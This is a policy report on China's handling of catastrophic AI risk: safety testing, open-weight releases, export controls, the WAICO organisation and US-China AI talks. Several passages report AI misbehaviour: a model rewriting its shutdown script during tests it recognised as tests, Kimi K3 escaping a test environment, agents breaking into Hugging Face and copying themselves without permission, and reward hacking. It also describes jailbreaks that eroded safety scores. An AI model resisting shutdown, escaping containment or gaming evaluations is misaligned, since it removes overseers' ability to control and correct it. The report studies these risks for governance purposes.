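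State-linked testing has also been inconsistent on this point. In April 2024, CAICT's first safety benchmark included tests for "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". A year later, according to ChinAI, CAICT's update reported only on hallucination, chatbots' tendency to make things up. CAICT restored tests for deception and loss of control in 2026.

The most detailed public test of a Chinese model is Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). DeepSeek commissioned and paid for it, but agreed the fee in advance and had no right to review or veto the findings. The testers covered the platform's four areas plus harmful manipulation, and compared the model with its predecessor, two Chinese rivals and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. They also tested DeepSeek's model with and without guardrails, the extra protections a company can place around a model on its own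 servers.

The testers found that the model's dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the best open and closed models in all five areas. It could help a user find and exploit a software flaw but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It also had limited ability to copy or improve itself. But in the shutdown tests without guardrails, in 40 percent of relevant cases it rewrote the script that would have switched it off. With guardrails, it did so in 12 percent.

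These percentages are uncertain because the model often recognized that the shutdown scenarios were tests. The true rate would be higher if the model was behaving well for the testers, and lower if it treated the exercise as a puzzle with no real consequences. A model with limited abilities can do little harm by resisting shutdown, but its successors may be more capable and also resist.

*Jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, were more damaging. When attackers adapted their prompts to the model's answers, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails restored between 18 and 47 points, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them.

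DeepSeek's decision to pay for this test is modest evidence that it worries about the risk. An unworried company would have less reason to chance a published finding that its product resists being switched off, although a favourable comparison with rivals could also help DeepSeek win foreign customers. The evidence is weaker because the results came too late for the public to use them in judging whether the release was safe. Judging by its name, the model dates from August 13, and Concordia AI published its assessment on November 26.

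Even late assessments seem to be rare. SecurityLab's *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (2026), an article from a Russian news site on Chinese AI, reports that only nine of 857 releases had a public risk assessment before launch. The figure is less damning than it looks, because such a large count probably includes many small models that could not cause a catastrophe, and companies may have tested others without publishing the results. The headline's claim that China threw out its safety rules goes too far, since those rules did not require such assessments.

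### Open weights, which nobody can take back

Publishing a model's weights is the hardest test of China's concern about AI, because Chinese companies and diplomats gain so much from it. Graylin found that chatbots and other text services earn little in China, so companies depend increasingly on customers abroad. Publishing weights also helps companies cope with the shortage of chips. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* says that a company with limited chips struggles to serve users and train its next model at the same time. If it publishes the weights, other people can run the model on their own machines, and the company still gets attention from investors and engineers.

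The government benefits too. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* says that openness broadens China's domestic chip industry and spreads Chinese technical standards to the Global South. According to The Straits Times, Chinese developers also defend openness on safety grounds, noting that cybersecurity teams can inspect and modify an open-weight model for defensive work.

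Chinese scientists are looking for ways to make the open release of AI models less dangerous. Researchers at South China University of Technology have trained models to give harmless, irrelevant answers to harmful requests, so that someone who asks how to build a bomb might get instructions for making coffee. If an attacker then retrains the model to be harmful, its general ability to follow instructions breaks down. The method did better than other methods on several benchmarks, but it would have to withstand every determined attacker for as long as copies of the model exist.

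#### GLM-5.3

Z.ai, also called Zhipu, announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026. According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026), it scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of reasoning about software flaws, while Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8 percent. In trials with universities and security companies, the model found 2,436 verified flaws in 269 major software projects. Some of the flaws were in Windows, Android and macOS, and many had gone unnoticed for years.

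Z.ai at first gave the model only to trusted partners, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a Concordia AI researcher who said that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of a model's weights. According to the same article, Z.ai screens risky requests, monitors the model's work and has trained it to reject malicious tasks.

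Safety concerns explain this delay better than the alternatives. If a model can find thousands of flaws, a head start lets software makers fix some of them before criminals have the same tool. A wish to protect know-how doesn't explain the delay well, because anyone could download the weights by October 22. Commercial motives explain part of it, since holding a model back advertises its power and Z.ai launched a service for finding flaws on the same day. But a company that cared only about sales would probably have released the weights at once to attract users, or kept them closed and charged for access.

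The restraint lasted less than ten weeks. Two of Z.ai's three protections, screening and monitoring, work only when people use the model through a service that applies them. The third, trained refusals, is built into the weights, but users can bypass the refusals with jailbreaks or train them away. The delay addressed misuse by hackers, not the risk of a model acting against its operators' wishes.

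#### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI handled Kimi K3 in nearly the opposite order. It launched the model on July 16, 2026, and called it the largest open-weight system to date, with 2.8 trillion parameters, according to AKE's *China* (2026). Independent evaluators ranked it third among all model families on several broad tests. Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights of a model that size take up about 1.4 terabytes, so few people could run it at home, but a criminal group could rent servers to run it.

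Concordia AI noted in its October 29 newsletter that Moonshot had limited Kimi K3's use for cyber offence after the model escaped from a test environment. The limits cannot affect copies that other people already have.

Moonshot's reasons for introducing the limits are harder to judge. The escape gave it a safety reason, and it also had a commercial one, since corporate customers do not want a supplier whose product is known for breaking out of tests. It may also have been preparing for regulation, because the government had proposed export controls on malicious-code technology two weeks before the newsletter appeared. Protecting know-how is the weakest explanation, because refusing to write attack code does not conceal how Moonshot built the model.

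#### The export controls of October 2026

Beijing had been considering restrictions since at least July, when RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) described meetings between officials and AI companies about export limits or licences for advanced models, possibly including open-weight ones. Shen (2026), in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reported analysts' warnings that regulation might soon change. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), published by the Washington think tank FDD, attributed the talks to growing concern about the models' hacking abilities. RANE's account gives more support to another motive, protecting Chinese technology, because officials were also discussing whether to make leaking or stealing Chinese model technology a national security offence.

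On October 16, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of the country's catalogue of controlled technologies. The draft would prohibit the export of 14 technologies and restrict the export of 26 more, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Of the 40, 23 concern AI, including large language models, agents and computing clusters. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit the export of technology for generating malicious code and restrict the export of technology for discovering vulnerabilities.

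Vulnerability discovery is what GLM-5.3 does well. The draft may limit the release of its successors, but its own weights were already public.

The ministries left companies a lot of room to do business. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes that the proposals cover the deployment of restricted models abroad but exempt access through websites, mobile apps and APIs, which let a customer's software use a model on the company's own servers. This exemption makes sense for safety, because a company can monitor its own servers and cut off a hacker, but it makes just as much sense for protecting know-how, because a foreign competitor can learn much more from a model's weights than from its answers.

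Protecting know-how best explains the catalogue as a whole. The draft lists computing clusters and solar technology beside language models, and no one expects solar technology to cause a catastrophe. The item on malicious code looks more like a safety measure, but a government may ban the export of a cyberweapon either to protect other people or to keep the weapon for itself. An export control also does not stop anyone from using the technology inside China or prevent a Chinese model from escaping its operators' control.

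The commerce ministry called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country. In Sinica's *Trivium China Podcast*, an analyst of Chinese policy says the state is trying to balance cybersecurity, controllability and the competitiveness of Chinese models.

The draft doesn't seem to threaten open release in general. By October 22, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration they needed to publish models openly and license them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026), which cites an account affiliated with the state broadcaster. Concordia AI said the controls did not mean the end of open weights. This fits what laboratory leaders told Graylin in July, that nobody in government was pressing them to close their models. He thought that the leaders might not have been informed, that officials might disagree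 among themselves, or that the planned restriction might be narrow. The October draft supports the last explanation.

Registration could still become an important safety measure. Officials now have a chance to examine a model before an irreversible release, which the earlier rules on AI services did not give them. If they asked for tests of hacking skills, knowledge of weapons and resistance to shutdown, and refused some applications, China would be giving up influence and sales for safety. If they only asked whether a release would give away valuable technology, registration would protect Chinese companies without reducing the danger. DeepSeek and MiniMax got through quickly, which suggests a light check, though they may have applied well before the announcement.

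After Xi's Shanghai speech, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, writing for Sinica, predicted that China would keep its commitment to open source but might tighten control over new releases and the distribution of weights. The Jamestown Foundation similarly expects "tiered governance" (分级管理), with stricter rules for riskier models. A tiered system would let Beijing restrict the few models that could do great harm while keeping the benefits of publishing the rest.

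### Money and staff

Safety spending would be stronger evidence if it were easier to separate from other spending. Shanghai AI Laboratory receives government support and has studied whether AI agents copy themselves without permission. Its researchers put 21 models in situations such as a sudden overload or a cut in their computing resources, and more than half showed a tendency towards uncontrolled copying. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report in the same line of research, proposes practical defences against attackers and "out-of-control risks".

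The same laboratory also trains its own large models, so its budget is a poor measure of how much the state spends on safety. Paul Triolo, one of Graylin's co-authors, considers it perhaps China's most capable tester of frontier models. But he found little public evidence that it has legal authority to demand a company's model before release, or that its findings affect whether regulators approve one. Giving the laboratory that authority would cost the government almost no money and would show more concern than a larger research grant.

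Companies have begun to build up their own safety teams. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had a new safety department by October 2026, and DeepSeek has worked on reducing *reward hacking*, in which an AI agent games the measure of success instead of doing the task. Reward hacking could lead to loss of control, but it also wastes customers' money, so DeepSeek would have reason to fix it even without safety concerns. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) argues that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a side issue. But in July, Graylin's contacts reported that most laboratories still treated safety as something they did to comply with the rules.

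Several of those contacts blamed the United States, saying that limits on chip sales leave Chinese laboratories with too little computing power for testing. A laboratory with few chips may indeed test less thoroughly. But a company that regards safety as a chore would probably use extra chips to train a bigger model, so more chips would help only if the company had another reason to prioritize testing.

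### How American practice compares

American companies have made more explicit promises about catastrophic risk than Chinese ones, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to dangerous limits. Some said their decision would depend on what competitors did. None of the nine companies in the index, which include DeepSeek and Alibaba, scored above C- on preventing an existential catastrophe.

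DeepSeek and Alibaba did not answer the institute's survey, but neither did Musk's xAI or the French company Mistral, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic risk and grades companies largely on what they publish, so a secretive company may get a lower score than its conduct deserves.

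Washington has been inconsistent too. In June 2026 the Commerce Department blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's most capable models because the models were skilled at hacking, but it had lifted the controls by early July. Like China's October draft, these controls restricted who could have a dangerous model but didn't set out how its developer should make it safe. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models but decided not to publish it. The European Union comes closer to what the scientists want, because its AI Act imposes binding safety duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk".

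State laws aside, American oversight has the same gap as China's, because neither covers research done before a model is released. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) points out that the approval period for new American models was voluntary, and that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from inside a private research environment, before that period would have begun. China's registration rules would not have caught the break-in either, since they apply when a company offers a service to the public. If loss of control begins during research, a government that checks only finished products will act too late.

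## What the World AI Cooperation Organization can do about catastrophic risk

Even a government that regulates its own AI laboratories strictly can do little about those in other countries, but an international organization could help governments act together. China founded one, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in July 2026. Its founders designed it mainly to spread AI to countries that have little of it. WAICO has no known power to inspect a model or delay a release, and China is the only member whose companies build frontier models. It could still reduce catastrophic risk in smaller ways, for example by training regulators or getting its members to agree on safety tests.

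### From a proposal to 38 signatories

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organization on July 26, 2025, the day China published the Action Plan. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* described it as a counterweight to Western rule-making and said it would offer training, research partnerships and open-source models. CGTN, the Chinese state broadcaster, described the proposal more gently, as a response to the Global South's call to bridge the "digital and intelligent divide".

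*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says the founding agreement is meant to help AI develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair" direction. Xi used the same three words when he made the case for WAICO in Gyeongju, South Korea, in November 2025. Safety has therefore been part of the official case for some time, but only as one of three adjectives.

Representatives of 29 states signed the agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026, the day before Xi's speech there. Eight more states signed at the end of the month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The table is based on the membership list in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*.

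| | Signed on July 16 | Signed on July 30 or 31 |
|---|---|---|
| **Asia and Russia** | China, Indonesia, Pakistan, Russia, Myanmar, Uzbekistan, Malaysia, Kazakhstan, Cambodia, Tajikistan, Laos, Kyrgyzstan, Oman | Vietnam, Iran, Brunei |
| **Africa** | Ethiopia, South Africa, Kenya, Algeria, Mozambique, Cameroon, Zambia, Senegal, Congo (Brazzaville), Lesotho | Tanzania, Sudan, Togo |
| **Latin America and the Caribbean** | Brazil, Venezuela, Cuba, Nicaragua | Dominica |
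| **Rest of Europe** | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

A 38th country had joined by November 3. An official of China's planning agency gave that figure at a press conference, according to IT之家's *我国正推动世界人工智能合作组织实体化运行进程，已有 38 国作为创始成员国加入* (2026). The foreign ministry's spokesman repeated it six days later without naming the new member. Chinese officials call all 38 countries "founding members", including those that signed after the ceremony.

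SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the organization's first 37 members account for nearly half of the world's territory and population, although China's own 1.4 billion people make up much of that population.

WAICO is much weaker in AI. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, India and every member of the European Union were missing from the August list, so none of the listed members was home to OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Mistral. One of the missing countries could in theory be the unnamed 38th member, but Chinese officials would almost certainly have announced it if a country like Japan had joined. India's absence is awkward for China because India belongs to the BRICS group and also claims to speak for the Global South. Thailand was not on the list either, although its prime minister addressed the Shanghai conference.

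Most signatories are also not yet bound by the agreement. China's legislature approved it on November 6, Xinhua reported, and the foreign ministry said this made China the first state to ratify. Officials still said they were preparing the organization and working to make it operational.

### What the signatories agreed to

The agreement is public, and SESEC cites a copy on Digital Watch, a digital policy website. It creates two main organs, a Council of members that makes decisions and a Secretariat in Shanghai that carries them out. The Council can set up working groups and other bodies. Any state may join, and the Council may admit non-members and intergovernmental organizations as observers.

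SESEC lists three priorities for the organization:

- **Capacity-building**, through training, joint research, technological cooperation and exchanges on policy.
- **Matching supply with demand**, so that a country that wants, say, software for diagnosing crop diseases can find a company or laboratory that makes it.
- **Support for the UN**, including its development goals and the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital technology.

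Safety is one of the broader aims, not one of the three priorities. The members undertake to mitigate risks and promote "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI". *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body for former Soviet states, adds that WAICO is supposed to harmonize technical standards, make different countries' systems work together and support open-source development.

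SESEC's summary does not cover voting, funding or how many ratifications the agreement needs to take effect. In August, Veronika Blablová, a researcher at a Slovak institute on Asia, wrote in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that little was known about how WAICO would work or who would fund it.

Those rules will greatly affect what WAICO can do about dangerous AI. If the Council decides by consensus, any member can block a safety standard. If it decides by majority, the smaller members could outvote China, which might make Beijing reluctant to give the Council real power. If China pays most of the budget, the Secretariat will find it hard to publish damning test results for a Chinese model.

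WAICO's members promise to follow the purposes of the UN Charter and to help the UN play a better role in governing AI, but the Chinese news outlet Caixin Global describes the organization as operating outside the UN system. WAICO is therefore not the institution China had in mind in 2023, when it supported talks within the UN framework about an international body to govern AI. The UN has meanwhile set up its own scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

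### What managing catastrophic risk would require

A new AI model might be able to guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, or might try to copy itself to outside servers. Someone has to test the model well enough to discover this, and other governments then need to hear about it. Governments should agree beforehand which abilities are too dangerous to release, and they need a way to check that the developer has withheld the model. These measures won't help much unless the countries with such developers take part.

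| What governments would need | What WAICO has so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Tests of dangerous models** | A role in harmonizing standards; joint research | Its own testers and a right to examine models |
| **Reports of incidents** | Exchanges on policy between members | A duty to report, and staff who would act on a report |
| **Common thresholds** | A Council where members could discuss them | An agreed list of abilities that are too dangerous |
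| **Verification** | Nothing in its known functions | Inspectors, or access to records and computers |
| **The states with frontier models** | China | Above all, the United States |

WAICO could make progress on the first two rows without a new treaty. The Council can create working groups, so it could ask one to write a common test for whether a model resists shutdown, or to keep a list of officials to call when an AI agent attacks computers in another member state. China could also lend the Secretariat experienced testers from Shanghai AI Laboratory, which is in the same city.

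Whether it will do so depends on what "standards" turns out to mean. A standard that lets a hospital in Kenya run Chinese software on its existing computers is useful, and members have good reason to want it, but it doesn't show whether the software would deceive a tester. The functions RCC reports are compatible with both kinds of standard, though interoperability and open source fit the first better.

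Thresholds are harder because a rule against releasing models with certain abilities would currently bind only China in practice. Other WAICO members, such as Laos and Lesotho, have no such models to release. China would be using its own organization to restrict its own companies while their American rivals carried on. A government very frightened of AI might accept that, but most governments would want the Americans to accept the same rule first.

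Verification also conflicts with WAICO members' promise to respect national sovereignty, although states can consent to inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency is an encouraging precedent because it helps countries use nuclear technology in medicine and power generation, while its inspectors check that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons. WAICO could similarly provide computing power to governments in return for their agreement to report AI incidents.

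But the analogy with the IAEA fails on the most important point, which is who needs to be inspected. The IAEA mostly inspects countries that do not have nuclear weapons, many of which want help with nuclear technology. In WAICO, China both provides the help and has the dangerous models. Inspecting data centres in Togo would reveal little about what a laboratory in Beijing had built, so the members would have to ask China, their main benefactor, to allow inspections of its own laboratories.

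### What came with the launch

Xi's offers in Shanghai better indicate what WAICO's members can expect in its first years. He offered developing countries in general 5,000 training places, or 1,000 a year. Even if only the other 37 members shared them, each would get about 27 a year. Training 27 regulators could do a great deal of good in a country where almost nobody can test a model, but Xi did not reserve any of the places for safety.

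China will also open AI application centres with the African Union, the Arab League, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization and BRICS (Ng and Chan, 2026, *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*). The centres give China a route to many countries that have not joined WAICO. As their name suggests, they are for putting AI to use. The MAZU weather-warning system is unrelated to the dangers of AI itself.

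The planning agency and other departments issued an action plan for AI development cooperation on the day of the speech. The plan has eight areas, and China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) names five: data, computing power, open source, applications and digital talent. The article's closest reference to safety is a hope that the global open-source community will be "secure, and well-governed". The agency also published ten case studies of Chinese AI cooperation abroad, chosen partly to show the range of countries and uses.

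The Cyberspace Administration of China has a separate initiative on AI agents that is closer to the problem, since agents have already broken into outside systems. If a Chinese company's agent books freight in Brazil and starts probing the port's computers, the two governments will need to know who is responsible and who can stop it. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who attended the conference and wrote about it for DigiChina, heard speakers at its smaller forums discuss whether agents should bear legal liability and which technical standards should apply when agents from different countries deal with each other.

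Johanna Costigan, DigiChina's editor-at-large, points out that the agents initiative has a section on "respecting diverse governance models". This is reassuring to governments that fear foreign rules, and countries can sensibly regulate shopping agents in different ways. Differing rules are more worrying for agents that can hack, because the weakest rules could endanger everyone on the internet.

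The countries that came to Shanghai also mostly asked for access. According to Caixin Global, Cambodia's prime minister wanted developing countries to get advanced models and computing power, and Kazakhstan's president offered to host a WAICO office for Central Asia. The Thai prime minister wanted AI to help fight online scams and human trafficking, and welcomed China's part in a Thai platform for sharing intelligence across borders. A system that alerts a neighbouring country's police to a scam within hours could also alert them to an AI-run cyberattack, so his request may have been the most relevant to catastrophic risk.

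### A voice for countries without frontier laboratories

The best case for WAICO is that most countries have almost no say over a technology that may transform or endanger them. Guterres, in *Remarks by UN Secretary-General António Guterres on Artificial Intelligence*, told the Shanghai conference that AI cannot be left to "a handful of countries, or a handful of companies". He noted that a third of humanity is still offline and that developing countries get very little of the hundreds of billions of dollars invested in AI. A commentary in China's state-run Economic Daily argued in November that AI governance is fragmented and badly under-represents developing countries.

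This argument applies to catastrophic risk as well as to economic development. An engineered virus would kill people in Mozambique whether or not anyone there had used the model that helped design it. A criminal group running an open-weight model, or an AI agent that had escaped its operators, might also rent servers in poorer countries if officials there were less likely to notice. Training those officials would close a gap that an agreement between Washington and Beijing would leave open.

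Guterres endorsed WAICO as a "natural development" of China's 2023 Initiative. But he also said that every nation needed a seat at the table, and that the table was being built through the UN's own Global Dialogue. He announced plans for a Global Fund for AI and asked for support for a UN-backed network of training centres, for which more than 20 countries had already nominated institutions. WAICO will overlap with both the fund and the network. His speech is therefore better evidence that he wanted China's help with training and testing than that he saw WAICO as the main place for governing AI.

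Guterres asked for more on safety than China had offered. He wanted "common approaches to testing, risk assessment and responsibility", and argued that systems that cross borders need international standards. WAICO could be a place to write them. He also praised China's open-source strategy as "an enormous global success", but did not say what should happen when a model becomes too dangerous to publish.

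A seat in Shanghai may give poorer states less influence than it appears to. They will be able to discuss how to share AI, but China's laboratories will still decide what to build, and China's ministries will decide what those laboratories may export. Costigan doubts that the promise of equality would survive a conflict with Beijing's political preferences. Her example is Taiwan, which is building a language model on its own government data and minority languages to depend less on Chinese models. China seems very unlikely to support that project in the name of cultural diversity.

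The members do have one form of leverage, as customers. Blablová expects Chinese standards to spread more through infrastructure and models than through documents, as governments and companies build on open-weight models that are cheap and easy to license. She notes that studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to jailbreak than comparable Western ones. She argues that if WAICO encouraged stricter testing, everyone who uses those models would benefit.

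She is right that this could happen, and buyers could bring it about. If 20 health ministries refused to use any model without a published test of its safeguards, Chinese companies would have a commercial reason to test earlier and more openly. But buyers mostly care about failures that affect their own services. A health ministry will want to know whether a chatbot gives bad advice about malaria, but may never ask whether the underlying model rewrites its shutdown script, so someone at WAICO would have to make sure that question is included.

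### A rival bloc and dependence on China

Several critics see WAICO as a tool of rivalry. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, writing for DigiChina, calls it a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies such as the Global Partnership on AI, which is linked to the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng and Chan that it could be viewed as an answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group that works on AI supply chains. Ng and Chan name Japan, Britain, Australia, India, Israel and the Philippines among Pax Silica's signatories, and none of these countries were on WAICO's August list.

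In CEIAS's collection, Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group, argues that WAICO only needs to make China's approach seem normal, not replace existing institutions. It would do this by convening governments, training their officials and setting standards, and members would then promote the same approach elsewhere. He expects this to mean deference to state control of information. His concern is well founded, given how many things Chinese officials mean by "controllable" AI. An official from Belarus or Myanmar could attend a course on AI safety in Shanghai and learn a better method of censoring chatbots.

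The bloc is looser than these descriptions suggest. Any state can join WAICO, and Brazil and Serbia already belonged to the Global Partnership on AI when they signed, so joining need not mean choosing a side. Pax Silica is a selective group, and it exists to secure chips and minerals, not to prevent an AI catastrophe. The main danger of two camps is that each develops its own safety tests and distrusts the other's results. WAICO could reduce that danger by inviting foreign testing institutes as observers, or increase it by writing standards that suit only Chinese products.

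Schaefer also describes WAICO as a way of pushing the Global South onto China's "AI stack", the chips, models and software on which other products run. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, argues that Xi's broader strategy is to make open-weight models the global default, because cost and access matter more to poorer countries than a slightly better benchmark score. SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative and leaves open whether the organization will lead to real pluralism or to the adoption of Chinese standards.

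Many governments may still prefer depending on China to depending on the United States. They can keep using a Chinese open-weight model they have downloaded even after a quarrel with Beijing, although they may need Chinese engineers or chips to keep the service running. Access to a closed American model can end overnight, as it did for foreign users of Anthropic's best models in June 2026. Blablová thinks such abrupt changes in American policy make China look like the more predictable partner.

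García Herrero is concerned that Chinese AI companies may lack the money to keep competing. Anyone can run a published model, so nobody can charge a high price for it for long, and competition among the companies keeps reducing their profit margins. Companies short of money are also likely to spend less on safety testing, which brings in little revenue. WAICO could make this worse by increasing demand for free Chinese models, unless its members or the Chinese government also paid for tests.

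### No hold over American laboratories

WAICO has no authority over OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and its members have little leverage over them, so even perfect WAICO rules would leave much of the world's most advanced AI development untouched. Schaefer wrote after the launch that China's offer was more attractive than its earlier efforts at technology governance, which had not been very successful, but that she would wait for a broader range of countries to sign. The eight named countries that have joined since July are much like the first 29, and none of the eight has a leading AI industry, so WAICO's reach remains limited.

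Supporters can fairly reply that Western bodies have no authority over Chinese laboratories either. The organization would not need American permission to start making China's best models safer, and that alone would make it worth having, because those models are now close to the frontier and millions of people can download them.

China could also use WAICO to propose limits for others to adopt. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group notes in DigiChina that more than 200 prominent researchers and former heads of state signed a Global Call for AI Red Lines in 2025, which urged the UN to set binding thresholds for AI. If the Council adopted even one of these red lines, such as a ban on releasing models that can copy themselves without permission, China would be accepting a limit that mattered mostly to its own companies. Washington could then respond by putting the same limit into an agreement with Beijing,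 without joining an organization based in Shanghai.

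## What China has sought in AI talks with the United States

In talks since 2024, Chinese officials have objected to American technology restrictions, insisted on equal treatment and wanted the UN to keep a central role. In September 2026 they agreed to exchange views on AI risks and to set up a channel for AI incidents. No Chinese official seems to have publicly asked the United States to agree on a specific red line, such as a ban on releasing models that can copy themselves. Chinese officials have not publicly accepted foreign testing of Chinese models or any way of verifying the two countries' promises.

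The two governments often describe the same meeting differently. American officials have announced several agreements in interviews, while China usually publishes a short written summary.

| | What both sides confirmed | What only one side reported | What they put in writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Geneva, May 2024** | They held talks on AI | American complaints that the Chinese avoided frontier risks | No agreement |
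| **Lima, November 2024** | People should control the use of nuclear weapons | Nothing of importance | That principle, without a way to check it |
| **Beijing, May 2026** | They would start a government dialogue on AI | An American aim of keeping powerful models from non-state groups | China's announcement of the dialogue; nothing signed on guardrails |
| **White House, September 2026** | An AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | An American claim that both leaders preferred the term "super intelligence" | Nearly identical sentences in each side's list of outcomes |
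| **Shenzhen, November 2026** | The leaders discussed AI | An American account of an agreement on military AI | In China's summary, a general appeal by Xi for human control |

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, the Americans focused on misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese criticized American measures against China's AI industry. Some Americans complained privately that the Chinese delegation was made up mostly of diplomats and general policy officials and did not seriously discuss frontier risks. One contribution to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* also notes that foreign ministry officials led the delegation.

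Only one side has made this complaint, but China's choice of delegates supports it. Diplomats can object to chip controls on their own, but they would struggle to explain how a laboratory tests a model for deception. China had scientists who could have explained it, including some who were already warning about loss of control.

That November, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control over nuclear weapons. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* treats this agreement as a result of the Geneva talks. The ChinaFile contributor writes that the Geneva talks produced no meaningful progress, but sees the Lima agreement as proof that the two countries can agree on narrow questions.

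The Lima principle is still the most specific rule on AI that leaders of both countries have confirmed, but it leaves much open, including what counts as human control. If a program combines radar signals and wrongly reports an incoming missile, an officer with a few minutes to decide and no other information controls the weapon only formally. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, so he wants the two countries to agree on red lines and more detailed ways of assessing the risks. He would also extend the principle to Britain, France and Russia.

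Official talks then stopped for almost two years. The United States left China out of a meeting of AI safety institutes in San Francisco, and the Trump administration at first showed little interest in resuming the talks.

### The Beijing summit, May 2026

Anthropic's Mythos changed that. According to ChinaFile, Trump's officials began to worry about what such a model could do to banks and other critical systems, and Chinese officials tried and failed to get access to Mythos. Even so, China's foreign ministry had no information to offer when a reporter asked on May 7 about plans for AI talks.

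Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15. Afterwards China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had held a "constructive exchange" on AI and would establish a dialogue between their governments. It did not say what the dialogue would cover. American officials gave more detail, but only in interviews. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, and Trump spoke of "possibly working together for guardrails", as ORF Middle East's *Chips Without Architecture* reports.

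Bessent's aim of keeping the best models from terrorists and criminals was hard for China to accept. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so it would mean restricting the releases on which Chinese companies rely. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had made a vaguer proposal that the two countries "check brakes before setting off", which could include almost any safety measure.

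CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* concludes that the leaders discussed AI only lightly. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, reports that they signed nothing on guardrails. Bessent expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but China never confirmed that schedule, and the talks began after about eighteen weeks.

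### New York and the White House, September 2026

Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng at the headquarters of JPMorgan Chase in New York on September 20, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). China's commerce ministry later called this the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations. The ministry's account, in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), lists tariff cuts, a trade council and an investment council but gives no details of what the two teams said about AI.

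China sent diplomats to the Geneva talks but later put AI under its trade negotiators, which made it easier to raise chip controls and AI safety in the same talks. But the United States also chose its Treasury secretary to lead its side, so the arrangement is weak evidence that China alone wanted to make safety a trade issue.

At the White House four days later, Xi said that the two countries had the capability and responsibility to "ensure the development of AI is always under human control", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Trump, who opposes new limits on AI, had posted that he wanted to keep it "exactly where it is". At least in public, Xi was more willing than Trump to discuss limits, though he did not propose any.

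The visit produced the clearest written commitments so far. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh. The two sides agreed to set up an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", hold the next exchange in November and create a channel for AI incidents. Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication, but the Chinese text does not connect it to AI.

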